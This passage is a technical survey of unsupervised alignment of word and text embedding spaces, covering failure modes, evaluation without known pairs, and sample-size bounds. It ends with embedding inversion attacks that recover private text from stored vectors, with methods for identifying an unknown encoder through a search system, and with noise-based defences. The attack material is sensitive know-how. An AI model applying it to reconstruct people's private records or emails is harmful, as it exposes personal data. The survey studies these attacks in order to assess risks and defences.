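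Both projects compared words whose translations were already known. They show where two languages have different structure, but not how often an unpaired map gets such words wrong. Translation experiments, for their part, have mostly sorted words by part of speech instead of abstractness. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, report these accuracies for MUSE, in per cent:

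| From English to | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.9 | 66.1 | 85.5 |
| Hungarian | 26.9 | 25.4 | 53.3 |

In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) also found verbs harder to translate than nouns and adjectives, and attributed this to verbs being more abstract. They did not measure abstractness, however, and verbs differ from nouns in other ways. A Romance or Slavic verb often has more than 60 forms, many of them rare. In Hungarian, where nouns also have many forms, nouns were hardly easier than verbs.

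Li and colleagues fitted a map from images to words using only nouns, then tested it on adjectives and verbs, with 1,690 candidates. The right word was among the ten nearest for 23% of adjectives and 14% of verbs, compared with 52% when they fitted and tested the map on a mixture of all three. They regard their result as established mainly for concrete nouns, and leave open whether a linear map can align some kinds of concept at all. The study did not measure abstractness. A clearer test would use human ratings of concreteness, and compare abstract and concrete words with the same frequency and number of meanings.

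### Different subjects and different grammars

Conneau and colleagues had tested MUSE mostly on Wikipedia, whose editions in different languages cover many of the same topics. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on 1.1 million sentences each from Wikipedia, the proceedings of the European Parliament, and medical documents. From English to Spanish, MUSE worked when the vectors for both languages were trained on the same kind of text, but its accuracy was close to zero otherwise.

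When two models are trained on texts about different subjects, individual words have different neighbours and the whole cloud of word vectors has a different shape. "Resolution" has different neighbours in parliamentary debates and in reports on medical scans. Medical text also has thousands of words for drugs and symptoms, which form dense regions with no counterpart in parliamentary debates. Because MUSE matches whole clouds, these regions disrupt its matching even if the words common to both texts are well aligned.

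The embedding spaces still shared much of their structure. Søgaard and colleagues replaced the adversarial step with a crude dictionary of words spelled identically in both languages, which they assumed had the same meaning. A Procrustes fit to these words gave reasonable accuracy in many of the combinations where MUSE had failed.

The same trick helped with difficult languages:

| From English to | MUSE | Identical words | 
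|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

Finnish and Estonian use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so one English word corresponds to many forms. This makes the spaces less alike, but it can't explain a score of zero, because using the dictionary of identical words gave much better results with the same vectors. The amount of text doesn't explain it either, because MUSE still failed when Søgaard and colleagues trained new Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words.

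About one run in ten succeeded for Greek, Estonian and Finnish, with accuracy similar to that for Turkish. These successes and VecMap's reliable results on English–Finnish suggest that the search failed in the other runs.

### English to English, with two training algorithms

Hartmann and colleagues drew two separate samples from the English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million words, and trained vectors on them with the five algorithms. The samples shared a language and differed little in subject. A correct translation maps each word to itself.

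| Training algorithms | Method | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both | MUSE, no pairs | 99.2–99.7% |
| Different | MUSE, no pairs | 0.0% |
| Different | Procrustes, 5,000 known pairs | 96.7–99.9% |

MUSE scored zero for all ten combinations of two different algorithms, even when both had learned from the same sample. Yet the Procrustes fits show that in every case a rotation would have translated nearly all the test words correctly.

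Hartmann and colleagues then looked for simple explanations. Centring the vectors and scaling them to the same length changed nothing. Søgaard and colleagues also found that the algorithm's settings mattered little. When they increased fastText's context window from 2 words to 10 for Spanish only, English-to-Spanish accuracy stayed at 81%, but accuracy dropped to zero when they switched the Spanish side to fastText's other training algorithm.

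The remaining explanation was the way MUSE searches for a map. It starts with a map that leaves every vector where it is, and trains it against a discriminator. With vectors from the same algorithm, the two networks continued to compete. With different algorithms, the discriminator's loss fell quickly and the map never recovered. A likely reason is that the two clouds differ in obvious ways, such as where the rare words lie, so the discriminator can still recognise the translated vectors after any small change to the map. Training then provides little indication of which way to turn the map.

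Hartmann and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination. They did not check whether the correct map scores better on MUSE's objective than the maps it found, which would have ruled out an objective mismatch. But other results make a search failure the best explanation. Given a good starting point, Grave and colleagues did align English vectors from two different algorithms without pairs. Li and colleagues found that the unpaired methods for words all failed between images and text. When they started these methods from a good map with some noise added, the methods could recover it, provided the noise was not too large. GeoWarP has since found such maps between images and text from scratch. (The radiology images and molecules that ConsensusAlign could not align are a different case, since wrong maps scored higher there.)

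A search can also stop at a map that is only roughly right. Patra and colleagues list English words that an unpaired method mistranslated into Russian but translated correctly once some known pairs were added to the training. Without those pairs, it translated "aunt" as "grandmother", "Uruguay" as "Argentina", and "comedian" as "actor". To show how this can happen, they built two clouds of points in which large clusters contained smaller ones. Unpaired matching always aligned the large clusters, but half the time it mixed up the small ones because the orientation was wrong.

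### Training one space to fit another

Instead of improving the search, one can train the vectors so that an easy search succeeds. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, keep a set of English vectors fixed and train the vectors of another language to minimise

L = (1 − β) L_text + β L_shape

where L_text is the usual word2vec loss and L_shape penalises differences from the shape of the English space. In the version that works best without pairs, they compute the cosines between all pairs of the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, sort both lists by size, much as VecMap does, and make L_shape one minus the correlation between them.

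In one experiment, Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors were trained on news, then mapped to English with VecMap. In the harder test, the English vectors were trained on general web pages with a different implementation of word2vec. The table gives top-1 accuracy as a percentage.

| English text | Training | Known pairs? | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Ordinary | No | 13.2 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
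| Web pages | Ordinary | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Web pages | IsoVec | No | 13.5 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Web pages | Ordinary | Yes | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

IsoVec made up for all the accuracy lost when the training text changed, and for Bengali and Ukrainian it beat an ordinary map fitted on thousands of known pairs. Accuracy is still low, partly because a million lines of news is not much training data.

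More text does not always help. When Marchisio and colleagues replaced the million lines of English news with 93 million, accuracy in mapping ordinary Bengali vectors rose from 13.6% to 16.0% with known pairs but fell from 11.9% to 5.9% without them. The larger corpus presumably improved the English vectors but made them less like the Bengali ones.

A later system, *GRI* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2023), uses known pairs and links English words with similar meanings during training. Its reported scores in the web-page test are 19.8%, 26.5% and 19.0%. But the linked English words include the correct answers to the test questions, which may account for part of the gain.

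IsoVec needs access to one model's vectors while training the other, so it can't be used to translate between two models that already exist. Developers who want their models to be compatible could use the same idea.

### Names and common words in the test dictionaries

Most of the accuracies above come from the dictionaries released with MUSE, which contain mainly common words, so they are weak evidence of how well a method translates rare words. Czarnowska and colleagues examined 12 of these dictionaries and found that most entries are among the 10,000 most frequent words of their language. The test sets cover only 3% of possible verb forms, and about a fifth of the test words are forms of a word in the training dictionary. For example, the French test set includes *perdent* ("they lose"), while the training set includes *perdre* ("to lose").

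The dictionaries also contain many names. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues had speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi label every entry, and a quarter were proper nouns. A first name has no meaning that could place it near its counterpart in another language, but the words that appear around it can align the two, for instance if both Wikipedias have an article about the same politician.

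They confirmed this by using known pairs to fit two maps from German to English. The first map used vectors trained on Wikipedia for both languages, while the second used German vectors trained on web pages and English vectors trained on a mixture of sources.

| Word type | Wikipedia | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Verbs | 57.9 | 55.5 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 66.4 | 59.4 |
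| Names | 83.0 | 37.6 |

In a dictionary with the average mix of these types, overall accuracy would drop from 71% to 56%. Without the names, it would drop only from 67% to 62%. Names therefore make a map look better than it is when the two texts cover the same people and places, and worse when they do not. Accuracy on the same 279 names was 89% from English to German but only 51% from English to Danish, whose Wikipedia is less than a tenth the size of the German one.

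Missing dictionary entries also distort the results, because correct translations are counted as errors. One system appeared to beat another by 6.7 percentage points when translating from English to Bulgarian. After Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked the disputed answers by hand, the gap was 0.1 points. Often both systems had found the right word, but the dictionary listed only one of its forms.

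### From Wikipedia to medical records

The main test of vec2vec has a similar bias, because the training passages and the test passages both come from Natural Questions. Jha and colleagues also tried the finished translators on 800 tweets and on 8,192 hospital records, without further training. For the fourteen directions between encoders with different base networks, average top-1 accuracy was 0.95 on Natural Questions, 0.92 on tweets and 0.21 on medical records. (The tweets were an easier test in one respect, with only 800 candidates instead of 8,192.)

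The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between translation directions. Across all twenty, it ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 on tweets and from 0.01 to 1.00 on medical records. The next table shows some examples.

| Direction | Cosine, Natural Questions | Top-1 | Cosine, medical | Top-1 | Mean rank, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,414 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1,030 |
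| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 346 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 23 |
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1 |

On unfamiliar text, the translators' cosines stayed high, but for most pairs of encoders their accuracy did not. Jha and colleagues nevertheless describe the translators as robust to such text, citing high cosines, high accuracy and low ranks. From GTR to E5, the average cosine fell by only 0.01, while the translator went from usually finding the right text to almost never finding it. Even so, a mean rank of 1,414 is much better than the 4,096 expected from guessing, so the translation still carried some information about the record.

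One likely cause is that hospital records share a format and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings should lie closer together than those of Wikipedia passages, and a small translation error can rank hundreds of wrong records above the right one. The perfect score from GTE to Stella shows that these two encoders do distinguish the records. Another possible cause is that the translator learned too little about medical language from Wikipedia passages, just as a word map fitted mainly on common words may translate rare ones poorly.

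A Procrustes rotation fitted to known pairs of medical records would help to show whether the errors come from vec2vec's map or from the encoders. If the rotation found the right record much more often than vec2vec did, the problem would be vec2vec's map, and training on unpaired medical text might fix it. If it confused the same records, the encoders would differ in how they represent the details that distinguish one patient from another, and no rotation could recover those details.

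## How can a translation be checked when no true pairs are known?

Researchers measured all the accuracies in the previous sections against true pairs they had held out. Someone with no true pairs has to judge a map using only the two collections of vectors and the map itself. Several signals can help, but a bad map can score well on each of them.

### High cosines without correct matches

Mean cosine alone is weak evidence that a translation is correct. When Jha and colleagues translated from GTE to GTR, optimal transport had a mean cosine of 0.70 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.00, while vec2vec had a mean cosine of 0.75 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.91. From GTR to E5, both methods had a mean cosine of 0.83, but top-1 accuracy was 0.00 for optimal transport and 0.84 for vec2vec.

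The way the baseline produces its vectors explains the gap. Optimal transport spreads each source text over many target texts, and the translation is the weighted average of their vectors. If the weights are spread widely, this average lies close to m, the average of the whole target collection. For targets vᵢ of length 1, the mean cosine between m and the targets is

average of (m·vᵢ)/‖m‖ = (m·m)/‖m‖ = ‖m‖

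A translator that ignored its input and always returned m would therefore have a mean cosine equal to the length of m. The baseline's results fit this explanation. Between encoders with different base networks, its cosine was 0.70 into GTR, 0.85 into GTE, 0.67 into Stella and 0.83 into E5, whichever encoder the vectors came from.

On medical records, the worse method had the higher mean cosine. In translations from GTR to E5, the baseline had a mean cosine of 0.93 but a mean rank of 4,010 out of 8,192, which is close to guessing. vec2vec had a mean cosine of 0.82 and a mean rank of 1,414.

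Subtracting each collection's average vector first, as Dar does, removes most of this effect. But computing mean cosine also requires knowing the correct targets. Without pairs, one can only compute the cosine between a translated vector and the target chosen for it, which may be wrong.

### MUSE's selection score and the value of the objective

MUSE chooses between maps with a score that needs no true pairs. Conneau and colleagues translate the 10,000 most frequent source words using CSLS, then average the cosines between the mapped source vectors and the vectors of their chosen translations. They use the score to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. In the one training run they plot, the score followed translation accuracy closely, and they found it a better guide than the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors.

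The score measures how close the mapped words are to their chosen translations, not whether those translations are correct. A map that sent every source word to the same target vector would score a perfect 1. MUSE avoids this by keeping its map nearly orthogonal, but a wrong orthogonal map can also score 1, as a reflection that swaps summer and winter does in the four seasons example.

GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign maximise a similar quantity, the average cosine after matching a batch of images and a batch of texts one to one. *From Pairwise to Collective* tests how well this objective identifies bad maps, using 161 maps fitted on COCO between image and text encoders. Of these, 124 had failed, meaning their FOSCTTM was above 0.05.

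The test uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed map has a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score that always ranks failures below successes has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. There are 4,588 ways to pick one of the 124 failures and one of the 37 successes. The objective had an AUROC of 0.873, so it ranked the two maps incorrectly in about 583 of these cases.

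The objective did better when all the maps connected the same two encoders. In the six cases where a pair of encoders had both successful and failed fits, it ranked every success above every failure. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose between restarts, although six cases are few. It doesn't show whether the best restart is any good. Keeping the best of four restarts still left most fits failing, presumably because all four had usually failed.

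### When the wrong map scores higher

The value of the objective also means little on its own. The next table compares maps fitted on true pairs with maps that GeoWarP's procedure found without pairs, for each pair of encoders.

| Data | Objective, true pairs | Objective, no pairs | FOSCTTM, true pairs | FOSCTTM, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.324 | 0.304 | 0.0015 | 0.277 |
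| Radiology images and text | 0.361 | 0.456 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Molecules and text | 0.272 | 0.521 | 0.056 | 0.510 |

The useless molecule maps have a much higher objective value than the excellent English–Chinese ones. For radiology and molecules, the wrong map also scores better on the objective than the right one on the same data, which is an objective mismatch.

To test the effect of more optimisation, the team ran five steps of the unpaired search starting from the molecule maps fitted on true pairs. The average objective rose from 0.271 to 0.471, but FOSCTTM worsened from 0.056 to 0.188, with all 20 pairs of encoders getting worse. On COCO, five steps from a map fitted on true pairs in the pooled spaces raised FOSCTTM only from 0.001 to 0.003.

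Both kinds of failure occurred on COCO when GeoWarP aligned one pair of encoders at a time. The team compared its maps with ConsensusAlign's much better ones on the same objective:

- In 48 cases, GeoWarP had failed but its FOSCTTM was at most 0.3. ConsensusAlign's map had the higher objective value in 44 of them, so these were search failures, and a better search could have helped.
- In 17 cases, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was above 0.3. ConsensusAlign's map had the higher value in only two. On average, GeoWarP's maps scored 0.520 with a FOSCTTM of 0.405, while ConsensusAlign's scored 0.486 with a FOSCTTM of 0.017.

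Searching harder would not have fixed most of the 17. ConsensusAlign succeeded there because pooling several encoders changed the spaces being matched. However, the comparison can only identify a mismatch when a better map is already available, so it doesn't help someone who has neither pairs nor such a map.

### Translating there and back

Cycle consistency also needs no pairs. It tests whether a vector mapped into the other space and back returns to its starting point. If the map is an orthogonal matrix Q, the return map is Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ = I for every orthogonal Q, even a random rotation passes perfectly, so the test can't show whether the translation is correct.

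In vec2vec, the return map is trained together with the forward map, so it can learn to undo the forward map's mistakes. When Jha and colleagues removed the dot-product loss but kept the cycle-consistency loss, vec2vec did no better than guessing. Cycle consistency also cannot detect an error that is a symmetry of the data, as proved in an earlier section.

A return map found by a separate search gives a more useful test, because a wrong translation passes only if the second search happens to make the inverse mistake. The four seasons, for example, have eight perfect matchings. If two searches each picked one at random, they would pick inverse matchings one time in eight.

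### Agreement between restarts

A translation in one direction can be checked the same way, by running the search from several random starting points and comparing the resulting maps. If two maps translate the same items differently, at least one is wrong. Such disagreement can reveal a symmetry that the objective does not detect. Five searches that each picked one of the eight season matchings at random would all agree only once in 4,096 tries. But if the searches share a computed starting point, they may all pick the same wrong matching.

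Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because if the objective favours a wrong map, a reliable search will find that map every time. This may have happened with the image encoder iBOT-B. When it was paired with the text encoder Qwen3-8B, GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM over five seeds was 0.428, with a standard deviation of only 0.008. A repeated error would produce similar scores like these, but so could different maps that are equally bad, and *From Pairwise to Collective* does not compare the maps themselves.

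The majority of runs can also be wrong. Only three of Jha and colleagues' 15 vec2vec runs between unrelated encoders succeeded. Failed runs may produce different maps while successful runs produce similar ones. A small cluster of similar maps would then be a good sign, but nobody seems to have measured this for vec2vec. Refitting on different samples of the data would guard against errors caused by one unlucky sample, but not against a mismatch present in every sample.

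### Comparing matches with those of other encoders

Restarts repeat the same comparison between the same two spaces. ConsensusAlign's diagnostic instead asks whether maps between other encoders support the same matches. It relies on having several encoders for each medium, all run on the same items. With seven image encoders and three text encoders, it works as follows:

1. Fit a separate unpaired map for each of the 21 combinations. These are the reference maps.
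2. To judge a map between image encoder A and text encoder B, discard every reference map that uses A or B. Six image encoders and two text encoders remain, which leaves 12 reference maps.
3. Draw 5,000 images and 5,000 texts. With each reference map, compute the similarity of every image to every text, then average the 12 tables. This is possible because a given row stands for the same image in every table, and a given column for the same text.
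4. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity in the averaged table. This is the matching that the reference maps jointly vote for.
5. Find the best one-to-one matching for the map being judged.
6. Compute the agreement, the share of images that both matchings pair with the same text.

Two random matchings would agree on 0.02% of the images. Agreement is low even for good maps, because the images and texts are not true pairs and many captions may suit a photograph about equally well. In the English–Chinese test, agreement was at least 7.7% for successful maps fitted to one pair of encoders and at most 0.28% for failed ones.

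On the 161 COCO maps, agreement had an AUROC of 0.974 and the objective had 0.873. Agreement got about 118 of the 4,588 comparisons wrong, compared with 583 for the objective. But agreement was slightly worse than the objective for choosing between fits for the same two encoders, with an average of 0.944 over the six cases.

### A cutoff that does not carry over

Separating good maps from bad ones requires a cutoff as well as a good ranking. The team used the true pairs in COCO to choose a cutoff of 2.07%, then applied it to other data. The table shows how many failures the cutoff missed and how many good maps it wrongly flagged.

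| Data and type of map | Failures missed | Good maps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, one pair of encoders at a time | 16 of 124 | 1 of 37 |
| English–Chinese, one pair of encoders at a time | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| English–Chinese, ConsensusAlign | no failures | 0 of 25 |
| Three small caption collections, ConsensusAlign | 1 of 1 | 13 of 20 |
| Three small caption collections, true pairs | no failures | 12 of 21 |
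| Molecules, ConsensusAlign | 0 of 20 | no good maps |
| Molecules, true pairs | 0 of 11 | 9 of 9 |

The cutoff worked perfectly for English and Chinese. But on three small caption collections combined, it flagged 13 of ConsensusAlign's 20 good maps and passed the only bad one. It even flagged more than half of the maps fitted on true pairs.

The reference maps are the likely cause. On the combined collections, most maps fitted to a single pair of encoders had failed, and on molecules all of them had. Their vote was therefore mostly noise, and a correct map would not be expected to agree with it. Low agreement can mean that the map being checked is bad or that the reference maps are, and someone without true pairs cannot tell which.

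The COCO result also depends on which reference maps are used. In the main test, a map for one DINOv2 model could be scored using maps for another. When the team excluded all reference maps that used an encoder from the same family, AUROC fell to 0.798, below that of the objective. Removing the same number of reference maps at random gave 0.903 on average, so having fewer reference maps explains only part of the drop. The rest may occur because related encoders tend to succeed together, so excluding maps from the same family as a good map removes some of the best reference maps.

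The diagnostic is also slow. Fitting the reference maps took 136 minutes, compared with 36 minutes for ConsensusAlign's own alignment. Someone who holds a stolen database of embeddings but cannot read the texts cannot use the diagnostic, because it requires running other encoders on those texts.

### Why CKA is not a blind test

CKA predicted well which spaces GeoWarP could align, but computing it requires both models' embeddings of the same items. Schnaus and colleagues consider predicting success from unpaired data alone an open problem. CKA also measures how similar the two spaces are, not how good the map between them is, so it would stay the same if a random rotation replaced a good map. Anyone who has the pairs to compute CKA can learn more by translating those items and checking the results.

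### What a few probe pairs can establish

A probe pair is a known true pair used to test a map but not to fit it. A bilingual speaker can supply such pairs for words, and anyone who can run both encoders can create them from any text.

A handful of probes is enough to detect complete failure. If a map is no better than guessing, the correct target is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that the correct targets for five probes all rank in the top tenth is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A map that gets only the broad topic right could still pass, so ranking each target among others on the same subject is a better test.

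Showing that errors are rare takes many more probes. Suppose a map translates a share p of all items wrongly, and n probes are drawn at random from those items. The probability that all n come out right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If they do all come out right, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00
p ≈ 3/n

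The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small.

| Probes, all correct | Exact upper bound on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

If 300 probes produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, because a true rate above that would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

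The bound holds only for items of the same kind as the probes and for a similar set of candidates. For example, probes from Wikipedia would not have revealed vec2vec's poor accuracy on medical records. Whether a translation counts as an error also depends on the candidates, since the right text is easier to find among 100 than among 100,000.

Using the same probes to choose between maps weakens the bound. With 15 maps that all have error rate p, the chance that at least one passes all n probes is at most 15(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 5.7/n, or 1.9% for 300 probes.

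Known pairs can also improve the map, but pairs used to fit it can no longer serve as an independent test. Adding ten pairs to ConsensusAlign's fit on COCO lowered its mean FOSCTTM from 0.0099 to 0.0058, and the standard deviation between seeds from 0.0040 to 0.0002.

### Why the average says little about one chosen term

In a vocabulary of 100,000 terms, an error rate of 1% still allows 1,000 wrong translations. A test with 300 random probes has only a 0.3% chance of including any particular term.

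Errors are concentrated in certain kinds of words, such as rare ones and those with several meanings, so the 1% upper bound on the overall error rate doesn't apply to every term. Suppose legal terms make up 1% of the vocabulary. About three of the 300 probes will be legal terms, and if all three are translated correctly, the upper bound on the error rate for legal terms is 63%. Mistranslating half of all legal terms would add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

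People also tend to ask about a term because it is unusual or because a mistake would be serious, so the terms they ask about are not a random sample of the vocabulary. Drawing all 300 probes from legal terms would bound the error rate for that group at 1%, if whoever supplies the probes is honest. Even then, "plaintiff" and "defendant" could be among the exceptions, since they occur in similar contexts and a map might swap them. The only direct way to check a chosen term is with a known true pair for it.

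## What private text can be recovered from translated embeddings?

Many organisations store embeddings of support tickets, internal documents and personal data in search databases. Some keep only the embeddings, to hold less personal data. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, that an embedding captures a text's meaning but not its wording. However, anyone who can run the encoder can check a guess at the text behind a stored vector by embedding the guess and comparing the two vectors. A correct guess gives the same vector, and a nearly correct one usually gives a nearby vector. Embedding inversion makes this guessing systematic to reconstruct the text or facts about it.

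### What inversion attacks require

In 2023, Morris and colleagues used Vec2Text to show that an embedding can reveal its source text. One trained model guesses the text from the embedding, and a second repeatedly revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target. In their best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token inputs word for word. It needs a large collection of texts with their embeddings for training, and it queries the encoder during the revisions.

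Later attacks need less data, training or access to the victim's encoder. TEIA (2024) learns from a small leaked set of text-embedding pairs without querying the encoder, but its reconstructions are rough. ZSInvert (2025) needs no training for a particular encoder because a general language model proposes candidate texts. ALGEN (2025) needs only a few pairs to fit a linear map from the victim's embedding space to the attacker's, where a text generator is already trained. Zero2Text (2026) also fits such a map, but during the attack, using the embeddings that the encoder returns for its queries.

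*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares these attacks and concludes that each requires either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. The comparison omits vec2vec, which needs neither.

| Attack | Queries to the original encoder | Text–vector pairs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | yes | many |
| TEIA | no | a small leaked set |
| ZSInvert | yes | none |
| ALGEN | yes | a few |
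| Zero2Text | yes | none in advance |
| vec2vec, then inversion | no | none |

Jha and colleagues translate the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker can run, then invert them there. Dar points out that this extends inversion to unknown proprietary models.

The attacker needs many vectors. Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec learned their maps from tens of thousands or more, and neither could probably learn one from a handful of intercepted vectors.

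### Topics of tweets and diseases of patients

Jha and colleagues first tried to infer facts about each text from its translated vector. They embedded a list of labels with the target encoder and picked the labels closest to the translated vector. For each of 800 tweets, they picked one of 19 topics. For each of 8,192 hospital records, they picked ten of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one applied to the patient.

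The table compares vec2vec with two baselines. One skips the translation and compares the original vector directly with the labels. The other uses the target encoder's own embedding of the text, which a real attacker would not have. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over the fourteen directions between different base networks and the six between BERT-based encoders.

| Test | vec2vec | No translation | True target vector |
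|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, different base networks | 30 | 11 | 29 |
| Tweets, both BERT | 34 | 27 | 31 |
| Patient records, different base networks | 20 | 9 | 89 |
| Patient records, both BERT | 53 | 66 | 98 |

On tweets, the topics inferred from translated vectors were correct as often as those inferred from the true vectors, but both were usually wrong. On patient records, translation between encoders with different base networks lost most of the information about diseases. Between BERT-based encoders, an attacker would have done better without translating the vectors in all six directions, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

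The disease test also lacks an important baseline. Hospital patients often have several conditions, so guessing the same ten common diseases for every patient might often succeed without embeddings. Jha and colleagues do not report how often this guess would succeed. The 20% result therefore shows that translation preserved some medical meaning, but not that an attacker would learn much about a particular patient.

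### What the email test measured

Jha and colleagues then tried to reconstruct text. They translated the embeddings of 50 Enron emails, applied ZSInvert, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information from the original email. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o found leaks in 80% of the reconstructions. On tweets, the highest figure was 67%.

These figures don't measure how often the wording was right, since one correct detail is enough for a yes. In one published example, an email about a television programme criticising Enron was reconstructed as a text about complaints from employees of "NROn". In another, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a mention of an upcoming expense statement, with a garbled date. Both reconstructions reveal what the email was about, which can be sensitive in itself, but neither is accurate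 enough to replace the original.

It is also unclear how often the judge would answer yes by chance, since two business emails from the same company can easily share a topic or a first name. A simple control would show the judge each email with the reconstruction of a different one, but Jha and colleagues report no such test. The sample is also small. With 40 successes out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, and that doesn't account for 80% being the best result among many model pairs.

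The size of the translation errors makes exact recovery unlikely. For vectors of length 1, the distance between a translated vector and its target is √(2 − 2cos). vec2vec's average cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 between different base networks correspond to distances of about 0.72 to 0.51. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate can severely degrade Vec2Text. In 768 dimensions, this noise moves a vector by 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28. The translation errors are about twice as large or more, though the comparison is rough because they are not random noise.

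### Exact text from commercial encoders

Inversion is much more precise when the attacker can query the original encoder. Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to the older open model GTR. They trained the attack separately for each encoder and tested it on 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

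| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related prompts were questions and instructions to a chatbot, not patient records. Many may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to reconstruct. The ranking of the encoders is tentative because Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once.

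The rates are well below the 92% originally reported for Vec2Text, but the texts were different, and Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five revisions. A more thorough search might recover more text. Even at these rates, someone with a large stolen database could read many short entries word for word.

### Identifying an unknown encoder

An attacker who knows which encoder produced the vectors may not need translation. In July 2026, Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify a search system's encoder even if the system never shows a vector or a similarity score. They assume the searched documents are public and the encoder is on a list of known candidates. The attacker sends a query, notes which documents come back, and compares them with the documents each candidate would have retrieved.

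In a test of 13 open models, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions were each enough to distinguish all the models when the system returned three documents per question. That number rose to 4,547 when the system returned five. Combining questions usually identified the encoder after a few attempts. Adding a second model to reorder the results, a common feature of search systems, did not prevent this.

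A similarity threshold, which withholds documents that match the query poorly, worked better. With three documents per question, a threshold of 0.6 reduced the number of revealing questions from 1,249 to 194, and a threshold of 0.75 reduced it to 8. At 0.75, E5-large-v2 still retrieved as many relevant documents, but for the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2 the share of relevant documents among the top 1,000 fell from 97% to 39%.

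For this attack, the attacker needs a search system to query and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one. Translation is more useful to an attacker when the encoder is private, or when the attacker has the database but cannot query the system it came from.

### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add random noise to every vector before storing or sharing it. If the encoder adds noise to every output, the noise disrupts Vec2Text by altering both the target embedding and the embedding of each guess. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 768 dimensions, even a correct guess has an embedding that differs from the target by a distance of about 0.39.

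Wang and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. It first learns to remove some of the noise, using only noisy embeddings, and then applies a version of Vec2Text. Its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original, was about 2.5 times that of ordinary Vec2Text on the same noisy vectors. A defence that stops a standard attack may therefore fail against an attacker who expects it.

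Noise is also unlikely to prevent translation. mini-vec2vec starts from the centres of clusters of about 1,300 texts each. Averaging that many independent errors divides their typical size by √1,300, or about 36, so a displacement of 0.28 per text becomes about 0.008 at the centre. The individual vectors would still be noisy after translation, but the map should hardly change.

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to choose the direction of the noise so that it hides personal information while doing less damage to other uses. Vec2Text's reconstructions from the protected vectors had BLEU scores below 3 out of 100 on all four datasets. The table shows the effect on classification accuracy (in per cent), alongside that of ordinary Gaussian noise.

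| Dataset | Unprotected | TextCrafter | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 95.5 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Drug side effects | 98.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| Film reviews | 98.5 | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| News topics | 86.0 | 74.5 | 63.5 |

TextCrafter did better than ordinary noise but still caused a loss of 11.5 to 23 percentage points. Vec2Text does not try to remove noise, so these results don't show how well TextCrafter would withstand an attack like that of Wang and colleagues.

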